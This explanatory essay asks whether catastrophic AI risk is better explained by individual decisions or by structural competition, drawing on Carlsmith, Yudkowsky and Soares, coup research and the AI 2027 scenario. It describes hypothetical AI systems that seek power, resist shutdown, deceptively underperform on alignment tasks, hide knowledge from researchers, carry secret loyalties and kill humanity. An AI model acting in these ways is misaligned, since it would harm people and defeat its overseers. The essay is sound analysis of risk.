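# Decisions or structure: what causes the catastrophe in arguments about AI risk

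## Two kinds of explanation for an AI catastrophe

Researchers who study AI risk use "catastrophe" for harm on the largest scale. The most extreme kind is existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People who think AI could cause an existential catastrophe disagree about what would lead to it. Some point to decisions, such as a company deploying a system it should have held back, a small group using AI to seize power, or an AI system turning on its developers. Others point to the conditions under which everyone makes decisions. They argue that if firms and states compete hard enough, the cautious ones fall behind and someone takes the dangerous step, no matter who is in charge.

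According to an *agential account*, a different choice by one identifiable person, organisation or AI system would have substantially changed the outcome. According to a *structural account*, no single actor could have changed it much by choosing differently, because incentives, competition or selection would have led others to the same result. Selection here means that some kinds of firm, AI system or behaviour spread because they survive, grow or are copied more than others, whether or not anyone intends it.

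### Misuse, accident and structure

The word "structural" came into discussions of AI risk with *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe 2019), a short article by two political scientists. At the time, most analysts sorted AI risks into misuse, where a person uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that both categories drew attention to the last step in a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the machine that failed. Each category also implies a remedy (stop the malicious user, make the engineer more careful) and so assumes that changing one agent would greatly reduce the risk. Their structural perspective assumes instead that in many situations changing one agent would leave the risk about the same. They compare such situations to an avalanche, where asking how the slope became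 so steep may be more useful than asking which event set it off.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the European railway system before the First World War as their historical example. On one prominent account of the war's origins, railway schedules were so tightly interlocked that a state had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and governments that mainly wanted to defend themselves had little room to wait. The trains ran as designed, and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still argue over how much the railways mattered, so the example is more useful for illustrating how a structural cause would work than as proof that one did.

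AI could shape a situation in the same indirect way. Nuclear deterrence depends on each state's ability to strike back after an attack. If AI let a rival track a state's previously hidden missiles and submarines, that state might feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis, even without wanting war. AI would then have made war more likely, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

Existing structures also influence how people build and use AI. In early 2018, for example, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the collision, but that engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt they had to impress a new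 chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

One can explain this crash by the decisions of a few engineers, who disabled a brake that would probably have saved the pedestrian. One can also explain it by structure, since another team with the same rivals and the same nervousness about its future might well have made the same tradeoff. The two explanations share the same facts but rest on different guesses about what other people would have done in the engineers' place, and one crash gives little evidence about that.

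### Two tests

Because the disagreement is about what would have happened otherwise, two thought experiments help.

The *one-actor test* is a slightly tidied version of the counterfactual in Zwetsloot and Dafoe. It considers how far the risk would fall if one actor behaved differently and the rest of the situation were held fixed. The starting conditions, such as the laws, the technology and the number of rivals, stay the same, but everyone can still react to the change. If a firm withdraws from a market and its customers go to a more reckless competitor, that counts as part of the result.

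The *replacement test* is to change which actors carry out which steps and see whether the story ends the same way. It comes from *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021), which retells one story of runaway automation several times with different actors in the roles. Critch also gives the example of a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them is distracted, the rest keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up. People at the front and back change places on the way, but the group still arrives. Critch calls a process with this property a *robust agent-agnostic process*. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who gave input on the concept and comments online as tkgilbert, emphasizes roles, arguing that the relation between producers and consumers in a market explains more about such a process than the character of any particular firm.

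The tests usually agree, but they can give different answers. Suppose only one company can build a certain dangerous system. By the one-actor test, the company's choice determines the outcome. But if its investors would dismiss any chief executive who held the system back, replacing the chief executive would change nothing. The verdict depends on whether the actor in question is the company or its chief executive, so it means little until that is specified.

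*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that Dafoe co-authored, gives a definition close to the one-actor test. It calls a risk structural when the harm arises from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, and when changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have been enough to prevent it. (An aligned system tries to do what the people it works for want; a misaligned one pursues something else.) The definition is useful because it covers more than human choices, so a disaster that one better-trained model or one working safeguard would have averted does not count as structural. But it considers only whether a change would have prevented the harm. Arguments about future catastrophes deal in probabilities, so it is more natural there to measure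 how much a change would reduce the risk.

### Twenty developers

To see how the one-actor test works, suppose 20 developers each have an independent 10% chance of releasing a catastrophic system. The chance that none does is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the total risk is about 88%. In general, for *n* developers who each have a chance *p*, the total risk is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Removing one developer lowers it by *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, which shrinks as *n* grows.

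| Change | Total risk afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 88% |
| One developer withdraws | 86.5% |
| Sixteen developers withdraw | 34% |
| All twenty cut their chance from 10% to 2% | 33% |

If one developer withdraws, the risk falls by less than 1.5 percentage points. A moderate improvement by every developer lowers it slightly more than the disappearance of sixteen competitors would. But if there is only one developer in the world, the risk is 10% if it goes ahead and zero if it stops, so its choice alone determines whether there is any risk.

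Having many developers supports a structural account only when the danger is spread fairly evenly among them. If one reckless developer out of 20 has an 80% chance of releasing the catastrophic system and the other nineteen have a 1% chance each, the total risk is about 83%, close to the earlier figure. Without the reckless developer, it drops to 17%.

The example also leaves out competition. The developers don't react to one another, and each one's withdrawal does little because so many other chances of disaster remain. If the other nineteen take over the departing developer's staff and customers, and its 10 percentage points of risk are split equally among them, each one's risk rises to about 10.5% and the total returns to 88%, so the withdrawal achieves nothing. If the withdrawal instead persuades the others to be more careful, it achieves far more than the table suggests, but we can't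 tell from the arithmetic which reaction is more likely.

It also leaves open who would bring everyone down to 2%. A research group might publish a safety technique so cheap that all twenty adopt it, or a government might pass a law that binds them all. In either case one identifiable actor has changed the outcome, so the one-actor test gives an agential verdict about that actor. Anyone who holds a structural account therefore has to explain why nobody can do this, or why those who can will not. Where the actors are states, Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest that nobody can because states have no legitimate authority above them to impose a common rule. They quote the American defence policymaker Bob Work, who expected the United States to pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from machine speed.

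### How both explanations can be true

"The engineers disabled the brake" and "the pressure on the unit led them to do it" can both be true. Critch says the same of agent-focused and agent-agnostic views, which are compatible just as chemical and biological descriptions of the human body are. According to philosophers of social science, the main reason is that the two kinds of explanation answer different questions.

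Haslanger (2015), in *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?*, takes an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. A teacher decides in advance that a class of fifty will receive one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary writes an original and thoughtful final exam and gets the A. Under this scheme she needed the best exam in the class, not just a good one, and if she had written a poor one, somebody else would have gotten the A. Mary's work explains why she got the A rather than Bob, but not why the class has one A rather than five.

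Garfinkel holds that every explanation answers a question with a stated or implied "rather than" in it. Facts about a company explain why it, rather than its rival, caused a catastrophe. But those facts may be irrelevant to why any company caused one at all, just as Mary's talent is irrelevant to the number of As. People who argue about "the cause" are often answering different questions without noticing.

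Haslanger adds two terms from Fred Dretske. A *triggering cause* explains why a process happens now, and a *structuring cause* explains why the process has the result it has. When Clyde stands up as the Queen enters the room, her entrance is the triggering cause. The etiquette required of her subjects is the structuring cause, because it explains why he stands up rather than claps or takes off his hat. Both explanations can be true, since they explain different things.

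Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit have a physical example that comes even closer to the replacement test. Water boils in a sealed flask and the glass cracks. One molecule struck the glass hard enough to start the crack, but the temperature of the water made it almost certain that some molecule would. Jackson and Pettit call an explanation by temperature a *program explanation*, because the heat ensures that some molecule will crack the glass without determining which one. Haslanger finds their general account of program explanation inadequate, but the example still illustrates what a believer in structural AI risk has in mind, with companies in place of molecules.

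None of this shows that structure is itself a cause. One family of theories treats causes as "handles or devices for manipulating effects", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*. In James Woodward's version, one thing causes another if intervening on the first would change the second. By that definition, both the engineers' decision and the pressure behind it could be causes.

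*What is social structural explanation?* (Ross 2023) builds an account of social structure on this idea. In one example, taken from Haslanger, Jason is poor and rides the first bus of the morning to a factory shift that starts at six. The city cancels the route, and he loses his job. He wanted to go to work as much as ever, but he couldn't get there without the bus. If the bus had run and Jason had chosen not to take it, his choice would have explained the loss. Ross treats structure as a *causal constraint*, which works together with individual choice and limits what choice can bring about.

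Ross also draws on Woodward for a stricter requirement, which matters most for arguments about AI. It must be possible, at least in imagination, to change the cause alone and see what happens to the effect. Haslanger explains the behavior of a part by the whole it belongs to, as when a dog treat ends up in a gully because it was inside a ball that rolled there. Ross replies that nobody can move the ball without moving the treat too, so the ball's movement does not cause the treat's movement in the required sense. "Competition caused the catastrophe" can fail in the same way. If "competition" is merely a name for what the twenty developers do, it cannot also cause them to do it. To support the claim, one would have to identify something that could be changed separately, such as the law on who pays for damage, and give a reason to think the developers would then behave differently.

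### Is structure a kind of risk?

If one event can have both kinds of cause, it is unclear what a claim such as "40% of the risk from AI is structural" would mean. Clarke and Whittlestone argue in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* that if structure is a perspective one can take on any risk, it makes no sense to ask what share of the risk is structural. One can still ask how important structural causes are to a given risk, or how much changing incentives would reduce it compared with other measures.

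Clarke and Whittlestone's examples often fit more than one of the usual categories. They count the Uber crash as a risk with structural causes and partly as an accident. Researchers who release language models because publication helps their reputations may be supplying people who generate misinformation, which is misuse with a structural cause. But Clarke and Whittlestone also single out some cases that involve neither malice nor incompetence, where capable and well-meaning people hand over control to AI systems step by step because that is the only way to keep up. When a reader objected that the Uber engineers had made a decision and that "accident" was the wrong word, Clarke conceded much of this. Clarke replied that things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, and often through a complicated mixture, so sorting risks by what they are "mostly" due to may only confuse matters.

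An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 specialists, similarly called the risks that arise when many AI systems interact "more a catalyst of other risks" than a particular risk of their own.

Clarke and Whittlestone are right about percentages, as the example of the twenty developers shows. The 88 points of risk can't be divided between the number of developers and each one's carelessness, because the two causes work jointly and reducing either to zero removes all 88. But Clarke and Whittlestone's argument doesn't rule out comparing possible changes. One developer's withdrawal lowers the risk by a point and a half, while a general improvement in safety lowers it by 55 points. A person who calls the situation structural can be referring to that difference. In this sense, a situation can be more or less structural, with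 no sharp boundary.

### Three distinctions that are easy to confuse with it

Later in the same paper, Shah and colleagues also describe structural risks as harms that no human or AI intends and whose causes unfold slowly enough that, in principle, there is plenty of time to counteract them. This description adds two contrasts, intention and speed, and neither follows from their earlier definition.

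Speed is the easier one to separate. The railway timetables, a standard example of a structural cause, were dangerous because they left governments so little time. Critch holds that agent-agnostic processes can arise whether AI develops slowly or fast. A slow catastrophe can also have an agential explanation, as it would if a single company spent twenty years making a country dependent on its systems and its board could have stopped it at any meeting.

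We also can't tell from the number of AI systems whether decisions or structure caused a catastrophe. One dominant system might emerge from a race that any of a dozen entrants could have won, with the same terrible result whoever won. And a million copies of one model may all exist because one company decided to release it.

Whether harm is intended is a separate question from whether its cause is structural. Deliberate harm can have a structural explanation. For example, once a dangerous capability has spread to thousands of people who might use it, arresting one of them barely lowers the risk. An accident can come down to one developer overlooking a fault that no rival was about to repeat. Harm can also fall between deliberate and accidental. A commenter on Clarke and Whittlestone's post lists the grades that lawyers use, which run from intent through known side effects, recklessness and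 negligence to true accident. The Uber engineers presumably belong somewhere in the middle.

Discussions of intention tend to bring in blame as well. Rohin Shah, the first author of the DeepMind paper, observed in a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* that "structural" sounds as if no specific person or organisation did anything wrong, whereas people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. The DeepMind paper's summary diagram likewise describes structural risks as cases where no single agent is at fault. But an agent can be at fault even when it has little influence on the outcome. Each of the twenty developers is to blame for taking a one-in-ten gamble with everybody's lives, even though any one of them could truthfully say that stopping would have made very little difference.

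## The view that misaligned AI systems decide the outcome

The example of the twenty developers relied on an unexplained assumption that some AI systems would be catastrophic to release. One long-standing explanation is that such a system would itself act against people. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, compares the danger with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. A capable AI system with the wrong goals would try to spread, and would adapt to people's efforts to stop it. If this is right, the AI system's own choice matters most to the outcome.

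### Why an AI system might seek power

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its standard form, first in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and then in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). It combines two claims. The first, the *orthogonality thesis*, is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at finding good means to an end, so a system can be brilliant and still pursue something pointless. Carlsmith gives the example of a program whose goal is to lose at chess. If it became more intelligent, it would get better at losing without coming to think that it ought to win.

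According to the *instrumental convergence thesis*, some intermediate aims help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom names five: surviving, keeping one's present goals, thinking better, improving technology and gaining resources. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds a sixth from later work, staying in positions that keep many future goals achievable.

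In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the main arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini imagine a system whose only goal is to prove mathematical theorems. It could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers. It couldn't prove any theorems if somebody switched it off, so it would also have a reason to prevent that. The system could come into conflict with people without being conscious or bearing anyone ill will.

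Both claims have critics. The philosophers Müller and Cannon think that an AI system able to threaten humanity would need a richer kind of intelligence, including the ability to reflect on its goals and revise them. Bales and colleagues doubt this, because people have threatened large parts of humanity without revising their goals in this way.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* raises a more serious objection: people often infer that high intelligence probably will go with bad goals merely because it *can*. Developers don't pick goals at random, and Carlsmith agrees that the orthogonality thesis leaves room for strong correlations between intelligence and goals in practice. So the thesis is a reason not to assume that a clever enough system would be good of its own accord, but we can't use it to estimate how likely bad goals are, because that depends on training.

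Philosophers also dispute whether power-seeking follows simply from having goals. Gallow argues that randomly chosen desires would bias an agent toward certain choices but not guarantee any. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that the catastrophe argument needs a strong version of the convergence thesis, and finds that neither the informal defences nor the mathematical theorems establish one. The argument needs a strong version because an agent can have a use for some extra money without having a reason to disempower humanity.

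Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a middle position. Tarsney finds some truth in the thesis but doubts that it predicts much in ordinary cases, because we often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power until we know what the agent wants. The thesis predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. If Tarsney is right, the argument is stronger for systems that could actually win than for systems with modest prospects.

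One way to avoid the catastrophe would be to build capable systems that have no goals of their own, which Eric Drexler considers possible and desirable. Carlsmith expects developers to build goal-directed systems anyway, because they are more useful.

### Six premises and a number

Bostrom's argument gives a reason to worry but no estimate of the risk. Carlsmith estimated the risk by dividing the path to catastrophe into six premises about the period up to 2070. He gave each premise a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

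| Premise | Probability in 2021 | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand what power would do for them | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
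| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's two lowest figures are for the third and fifth premises. On the third, Carlsmith thought it would be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power under any conditions, but was much less sure how hard it would be to build one that behaves well under the conditions it actually meets, which is all developers need. The fifth figure is low because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far short of all of humanity losing control.

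Carlsmith described his overall estimate as unstable. It moved between 1% and 10% with his mood, and it ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he used low and high values for each premise. In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10%, in a note that gave only the new total.

The first figure is probably the most out of date, since it was a forecast about technology. If we treat that premise as settled and keep the other figures unchanged, the total rises to about 8%. If we treat the incentives as settled too, it rises to about 10%. The larger disagreements therefore concern the last four premises. A total above 80% requires a probability of about 95% for each of them.

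Estimates since then have not converged. Bales and colleagues describe a small group of pessimists who expect extinction by default, others who think a catastrophe is unlikely but worth preventing, and sceptics such as Thorstad who question whether the risk is significant.

### Why Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They hold that anyone who builds superhuman AI will lose control of it by default (AI Frontiers, *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, 2025).

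Their first reason is that developers reward behaviour, and many different motives can produce the same behaviour. In an online supplement, *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained ...*, they imagine training an AI to paint a barn red. The AI might come to care about red barns, or it might come to like bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks. Nobody could tell the difference during training. A much more intelligent system with new options might act on any of these motives in ways that have nothing to do with barns.

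Yudkowsky and Soares's main analogy is evolution, which "trained" humans to reproduce but left them with desires only loosely connected to reproduction. They ran an online poll in which a superbeing offers, for one dollar, to give each of a million children one of your chromosomes. Genetically, that equals about 21,739 children of your own. About 49% of the more than 1,500 respondents refused. Yudkowsky and Soares warn against taking the poll too seriously, since some people may have distrusted the superbeing.

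*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* compares gradient descent, the method that adjusts a model's internal numbers little by little toward better scores, to breeding. A developer who uses it for a particular task resembles a breeder more than blind evolution, because the developer has a result in mind. This is a fair objection, and it suggests that developers have more control than the comparison with evolution implies. But a breeder also selects animals by what they do, and Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about motives that don't visibly affect behaviour until conditions change. Their argument gives good reason to doubt that friendly behaviour will last, but less reason to be sure that it won't. The reviewer in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* also thinks that the book proves less than it claims.

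Their second reason is that humanity could not recover from the first serious failure. Yudkowsky develops this in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence. One of his examples is the Viking 1 lander on Mars. In 1982, NASA sent it a software update to protect its ageing battery. The engineers had prepared a way to send corrections, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive them.

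Yudkowsky argues that researchers working on superintelligence can safely experiment only on systems too weak to kill everyone. They then have to trust, he says, that their findings hold for a system strong enough to do so. He compares this to lending somebody ten dollars to find out whether they would steal a billion.

Other researchers had objected to earlier versions of this argument. Paul Christiano expects experiments and trial and error to teach us a lot about alignment. Sam Marks points out that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it. Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, places the crucial moment at the point when AI systems could first overpower humanity, and adds that people can learn from smaller failures before then. Yudkowsky doesn't deny any of this, but he thinks people won't learn enough.

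The remaining disagreement is about quantity, as a commenter on Yudkowsky's post observes, and analogies can't settle it. Viking 1 shows that engineers can lose the ability to correct a system, but it had worked on Mars for six years before that happened.

Another commenter asks whether an AI system would also have only one try at taking over. It might, but only if people used its failure to prevent further attempts. Otherwise they would have to stop every later attempt, since a single success would be enough. A third commenter notes that people's failure is final only if the system wants to seize power. People could survive a system that merely cheats at its tasks, and learn from it.

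### Would early failures give warning?

Carlsmith expects weaker systems to misbehave while people can still stop them. He calls such incidents "warning shots" and gives them as one reason the fourth premise might be false. But he doesn't think we can rely on them. Developers who penalise a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies they can detect. More capable systems can also better predict what people will notice, so the problem may seem to go away when it has only become harder to see. And some developers may carry on even when everyone knows about the danger, as many countries and companies have with climate change.

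In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that a warning almost has to come from an AI system too weak to win, so people may draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, for example, companies might say they had to hurry to build a better AI for defence.

Another supplement, *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, compares AI companies to OceanGate, whose tourist submersible Titan imploded in 2023. OceanGate had fitted the hull with sensors to warn of trouble. In July 2022, passengers heard a loud bang and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. Nobody at the company recognised this as an emergency, and Titan kept diving.

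Yudkowsky and Soares use the story to show that measurements are of little use without a theory to interpret them. But people's decisions also contributed to the disaster. In 2018, OceanGate's director of marine operations told senior management that the design was unsafe and that monitoring wouldn't be enough, and the company fired him. If management had listened, everyone aboard would probably have lived.

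### Whose decisions matter

In Carlsmith's version, people get several chances to avert the catastrophe. A developer decides whether to train a system and then, after testing it, whether to deploy it. If the deployed system starts seeking power, people may still be able to shut it down, which would be easy if it had only tried to open a Bitcoin wallet but much harder if it had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers. Deployment is the most important human decision, because many developers with different levels of caution will be tempted to release systems that seem useful and safe, partly to keep up with competitors. The AI system also decides when to turn on people, and it might behave well for years after deployment, until the likely gain outweighs the risk of detection.

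Yudkowsky and Soares think people can affect the outcome almost entirely through the decision whether to build the system. Once a hostile superintelligence exists, they think humanity has essentially lost, so a decision not to deploy it or to shut it down would come too late. The system still chooses to act against people, but they consider that choice nearly inevitable given the goals training would have left it with.

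By the one-actor test, their account is agential about the AI system. If the first superintelligence had wanted what people want, it would not have killed them. The result is less clear when many misaligned systems compete and cooperate, and people lose power to all of them together. Carlsmith also considers this case, and points out that no single human rules the world, but chimpanzees are still powerless. If one of those systems behaved well, people could still lose power to the rest.

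The replacement test gives a different result even for a single superintelligence. If instrumental convergence holds, replacing the system with one that has a different goal usually leads to the same outcome, because power is useful for most goals. The outcome would change only if the new system had the right goals or had no use for power over people. The AI system makes the decisive choice, but we could have predicted that choice without knowing the system's exact goal.

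Replacing the builder changes even less, because Yudkowsky and Soares think that no company understands AI well enough to control what a superintelligence would want. The "anyone" in the book's title includes careful companies as well as reckless ones. Their account of the builders is therefore largely structural, but competition is not the main reason, since a company with no rivals would also fail if it used today's methods.

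The two tests give different results for that lone company. It makes no difference which company it is, but its decision whether to build determines the outcome. With even one rival, that decision would matter much less. If, for illustration, each company had an independent 95% chance of causing a catastrophe, one of them stopping would lower the total risk only from 99.75% to 95%.

Individual developers matter more in Carlsmith's version. Some are more cautious than others, and a developer that found a cheap way to stop AI systems from seeking power could make the third premise false for everyone. But if the method were expensive or made systems less capable, developers who used it would fall behind those who didn't. Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity can still choose not to build superintelligence, but no single company can make that choice for the others.

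## The view that particular people decide the outcome

Yudkowsky and Soares think individual builders have little influence over the outcome, because they expect any superintelligence to escape its makers' control. Other writers expect that at least some powerful systems will do what their controllers want, or that people will get a real chance to stop the ones that don't. They also expect very few people to be in charge of the strongest systems when it matters. If they are right, the outcome depends heavily on what those people want and whether they take a warning seriously.

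### Seizing power without followers

Rulers have always needed soldiers to fire, officials to carry out orders, and workers to turn up, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet leadership detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Commanders of elite units refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could remove this limit. They worry that a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. The people most likely to try are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of top AI companies, since they already hold positions that could let them direct powerful systems.

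If AI systems can do the work of soldiers and civil servants, a leader's simplest route is to replace the people who might refuse orders with systems that obey only the leader. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional forecast, has an appendix on such power grabs. Once an army of AI-controlled drones and robots is stronger than the human army, it no longer matters what human soldiers are willing to fight for. The new ruler could then do without the supporters who helped with the coup, and a general strike would achieve little if machines could do the strikers' jobs.

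A leader might not be able to demand such obedience openly. Davidson and colleagues therefore consider *secret loyalties*, where an AI system appears to serve its company or the law but really works for one person. If AI systems do most of a company's research, the chief executive could tell them to build successors that are secretly loyal to him or her, and those successors could pass the loyalty on to the next generation. The armed forces might eventually buy these later systems. Perhaps few people would follow the research closely enough to notice, and according to *AI 2027*, the original instruction would probably not even be illegal.

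Researchers have trained language models to behave normally until a trigger appears, so a planted behaviour can stay hidden. But a response to a trigger is much simpler than a loyalty that has to guide years of planning and survive repeated retraining. The experiments make secret loyalties more plausible without showing that anyone could build one that lasts.

A plotter would also benefit from exclusive access to the best systems, which could help with strategy, hacking and weapons design while everyone else had weaker ones. The plotter could refuse rivals the same advice or give them subtly bad advice. Exclusive access would also make secret loyalties harder to find, since outside inspectors would have to examine a system more capable than any of their own tools.

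All of this assumes that the AI systems stay loyal. A commenter on the coup report points out that someone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it with the seizure and can't easily have people oversee it. The attempt might therefore hand power to a misaligned system. If developers can make AI systems loyal to one person, they can very likely also make them follow the law, as *AI 2027* acknowledges. In that case, the people in charge of training can allow or prevent a coup, which supports the agential account.

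The one-actor test gives a clear result when only one person can carry out a coup, because the coup doesn't happen if that person decides against it. If two people can, each has a reason to act before the other. In *AI 2027*, a company executive might reason that the President will soon order the AI systems to be loyal to him personally, so it is better to move first. The President might reason that nobody elected the executive who currently controls the systems. People have this fear outside fiction too. Court documents include an old email in which Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Elon Musk and Sam Altman that the company's goal was partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Musk had worried that Demis Hassabis of the rival company DeepMind could create such a dictatorship,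 and Sutskever replied that it would also be a bad idea to set up OpenAI so that Musk could become a dictator.

Whether a replacement would do the same depends on how many people would seize power if they could. If one in twenty would, the chance of an attempt is 5% with one person in a position to try, and about 40% with ten people who each decide independently. But ten people with equally strong systems can also expose and resist one another, so an attempt is less likely to succeed. Spreading access makes it less important who any one of them is, and may either raise or lower the total risk.

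Even if someone was bound to seize power, it would matter who did. Unlike earlier dictators, a ruler served entirely by loyal machines would not have to keep generals and officials content, so the ruler's character would have an unusually large effect on how everyone else lived.

### The vote in *AI 2027*

The outcome of the main story in *AI 2027* depends on a decision by ten people. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. By September 2027, OpenBrain has an AI researcher called Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and runs as 300,000 copies. Agent-4 is misaligned and plans to build its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 rather than OpenBrain.

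OpenBrain's safety researchers become suspicious of Agent-4. When they add random noise to its internal workings, it gets better at some alignment tasks, as if it had been using part of its ability to do them badly on purpose. Instruments that roughly track the model's thoughts also suggest that it thinks a lot about deception and takeover, sometimes during unrelated work. Other experiments show that if a model were scheming, the team's current methods could not reliably detect or remove the scheming.

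None of this proves that Agent-4 is scheming. The instruments are known for false alarms, and Agent-4 may have innocent reasons to think about takeover, since it does alignment research. The safety team wants to stop using it and go back to the weaker Agent-3. OpenBrain's leaders hesitate because DeepCent is only two months behind. Then a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and in the uproar the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials.

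The story then splits. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes a few quick fixes, the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 builds Agent-5 as planned. Agent-5 wins the trust of the government and the armed forces. The American and Chinese AI systems later arrange a peace treaty between their countries that serves the systems' own interests. In 2030, their joint successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

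In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts the link that lets copies of Agent-4 share thoughts, brings in dozens of outside experts and questions the copies separately. The copies contradict one another, and the researchers discover that Agent-4 has been hiding what it knows about how AI systems work. They shut it down and build a less capable model that reasons in readable English, which they use to develop safer successors. To protect OpenBrain's lead, the President forces five other American companies to stop their most advanced projects and sell OpenBrain most of their computing power. Humanity survives, although DeepCent's AI is still misaligned and receives a share of the resources in space.

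The authors first wrote the race ending, which they found the most plausible course of events. They then looked for the most likely way people could stay in control from the same starting point. They prefer the vote for slowing down, but don't recommend much else in that ending.

By the one-actor test, no decision could matter more than the committee's. The committee votes 6–4 for racing in one ending and 6–4 against it in the other, so two members changing sides would switch the outcome. If only one did, the vote would be tied, and the story has no rule for ties. The committee as a whole therefore determines the outcome, but perhaps none of its members could do so alone. The whistleblower might have more influence than any of them, because without the leak there would have been much less public pressure and possibly no committee.

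The replacement test gives less support to the view that particular people decide the outcome. Any other committee would hear the same inconclusive evidence and the same warning about DeepCent. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, agreed in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that they thought the race ending more likely, which suggests that they expected most committees in that position to race. In the slowdown ending, different people under similar pressure also make the mistake that OpenBrain's committee has just avoided. DeepCent suspects that its own model has the same fault as Agent-4, but it can't slow down without falling further behind, so China's leaders choose an untested method that promises safety without much sacrifice, and it fails.

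The right vote would also not guarantee a good outcome. Lifland told AXRP that the team tried to write a good ending in which solving alignment takes longer than two or three months, but every version needed implausible assumptions about international politics. The slowdown ending therefore depends on alignment being solvable in a short time. If the chance of that were 30%, and racing meant certain catastrophe, the ten people voting to slow down would have a very large effect, lowering the risk by 30 percentage points, but a 70% chance of catastrophe would remain.

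We can't tell from the scenario how much such a vote would matter in reality, because its authors chose where the story branches. It is more useful for showing what has to be true for the vote to matter. OpenBrain's lead must be large enough to give some of it up, the warning must come before Agent-4 has too much control, and the group making the decision must be small enough to decide quickly.

In the slowdown ending, between ten and twenty executives and officials end up in control of superintelligent AI. An appendix finds it plausible that they would eventually hand their power to democratic institutions, but also that they would keep it for good. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing the team's later work, are harsher and describe this ending as an irreversible concentration of power. Either way, people who have avoided an AI takeover still have to prevent the kind of coup that Davidson and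 colleagues fear.

### What the forecasters have changed

The year in the title was uncertain from the start. When the team began writing, 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median estimate for when AI could automate all human work, but he had moved it later by the time they published. The team has since focused on an earlier milestone, the "automated coder", reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

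*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, a further revision in mid-2026, estimated that AI was progressing about 70–90% as fast as in the forecasters' story. At 75% of the story's speed, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

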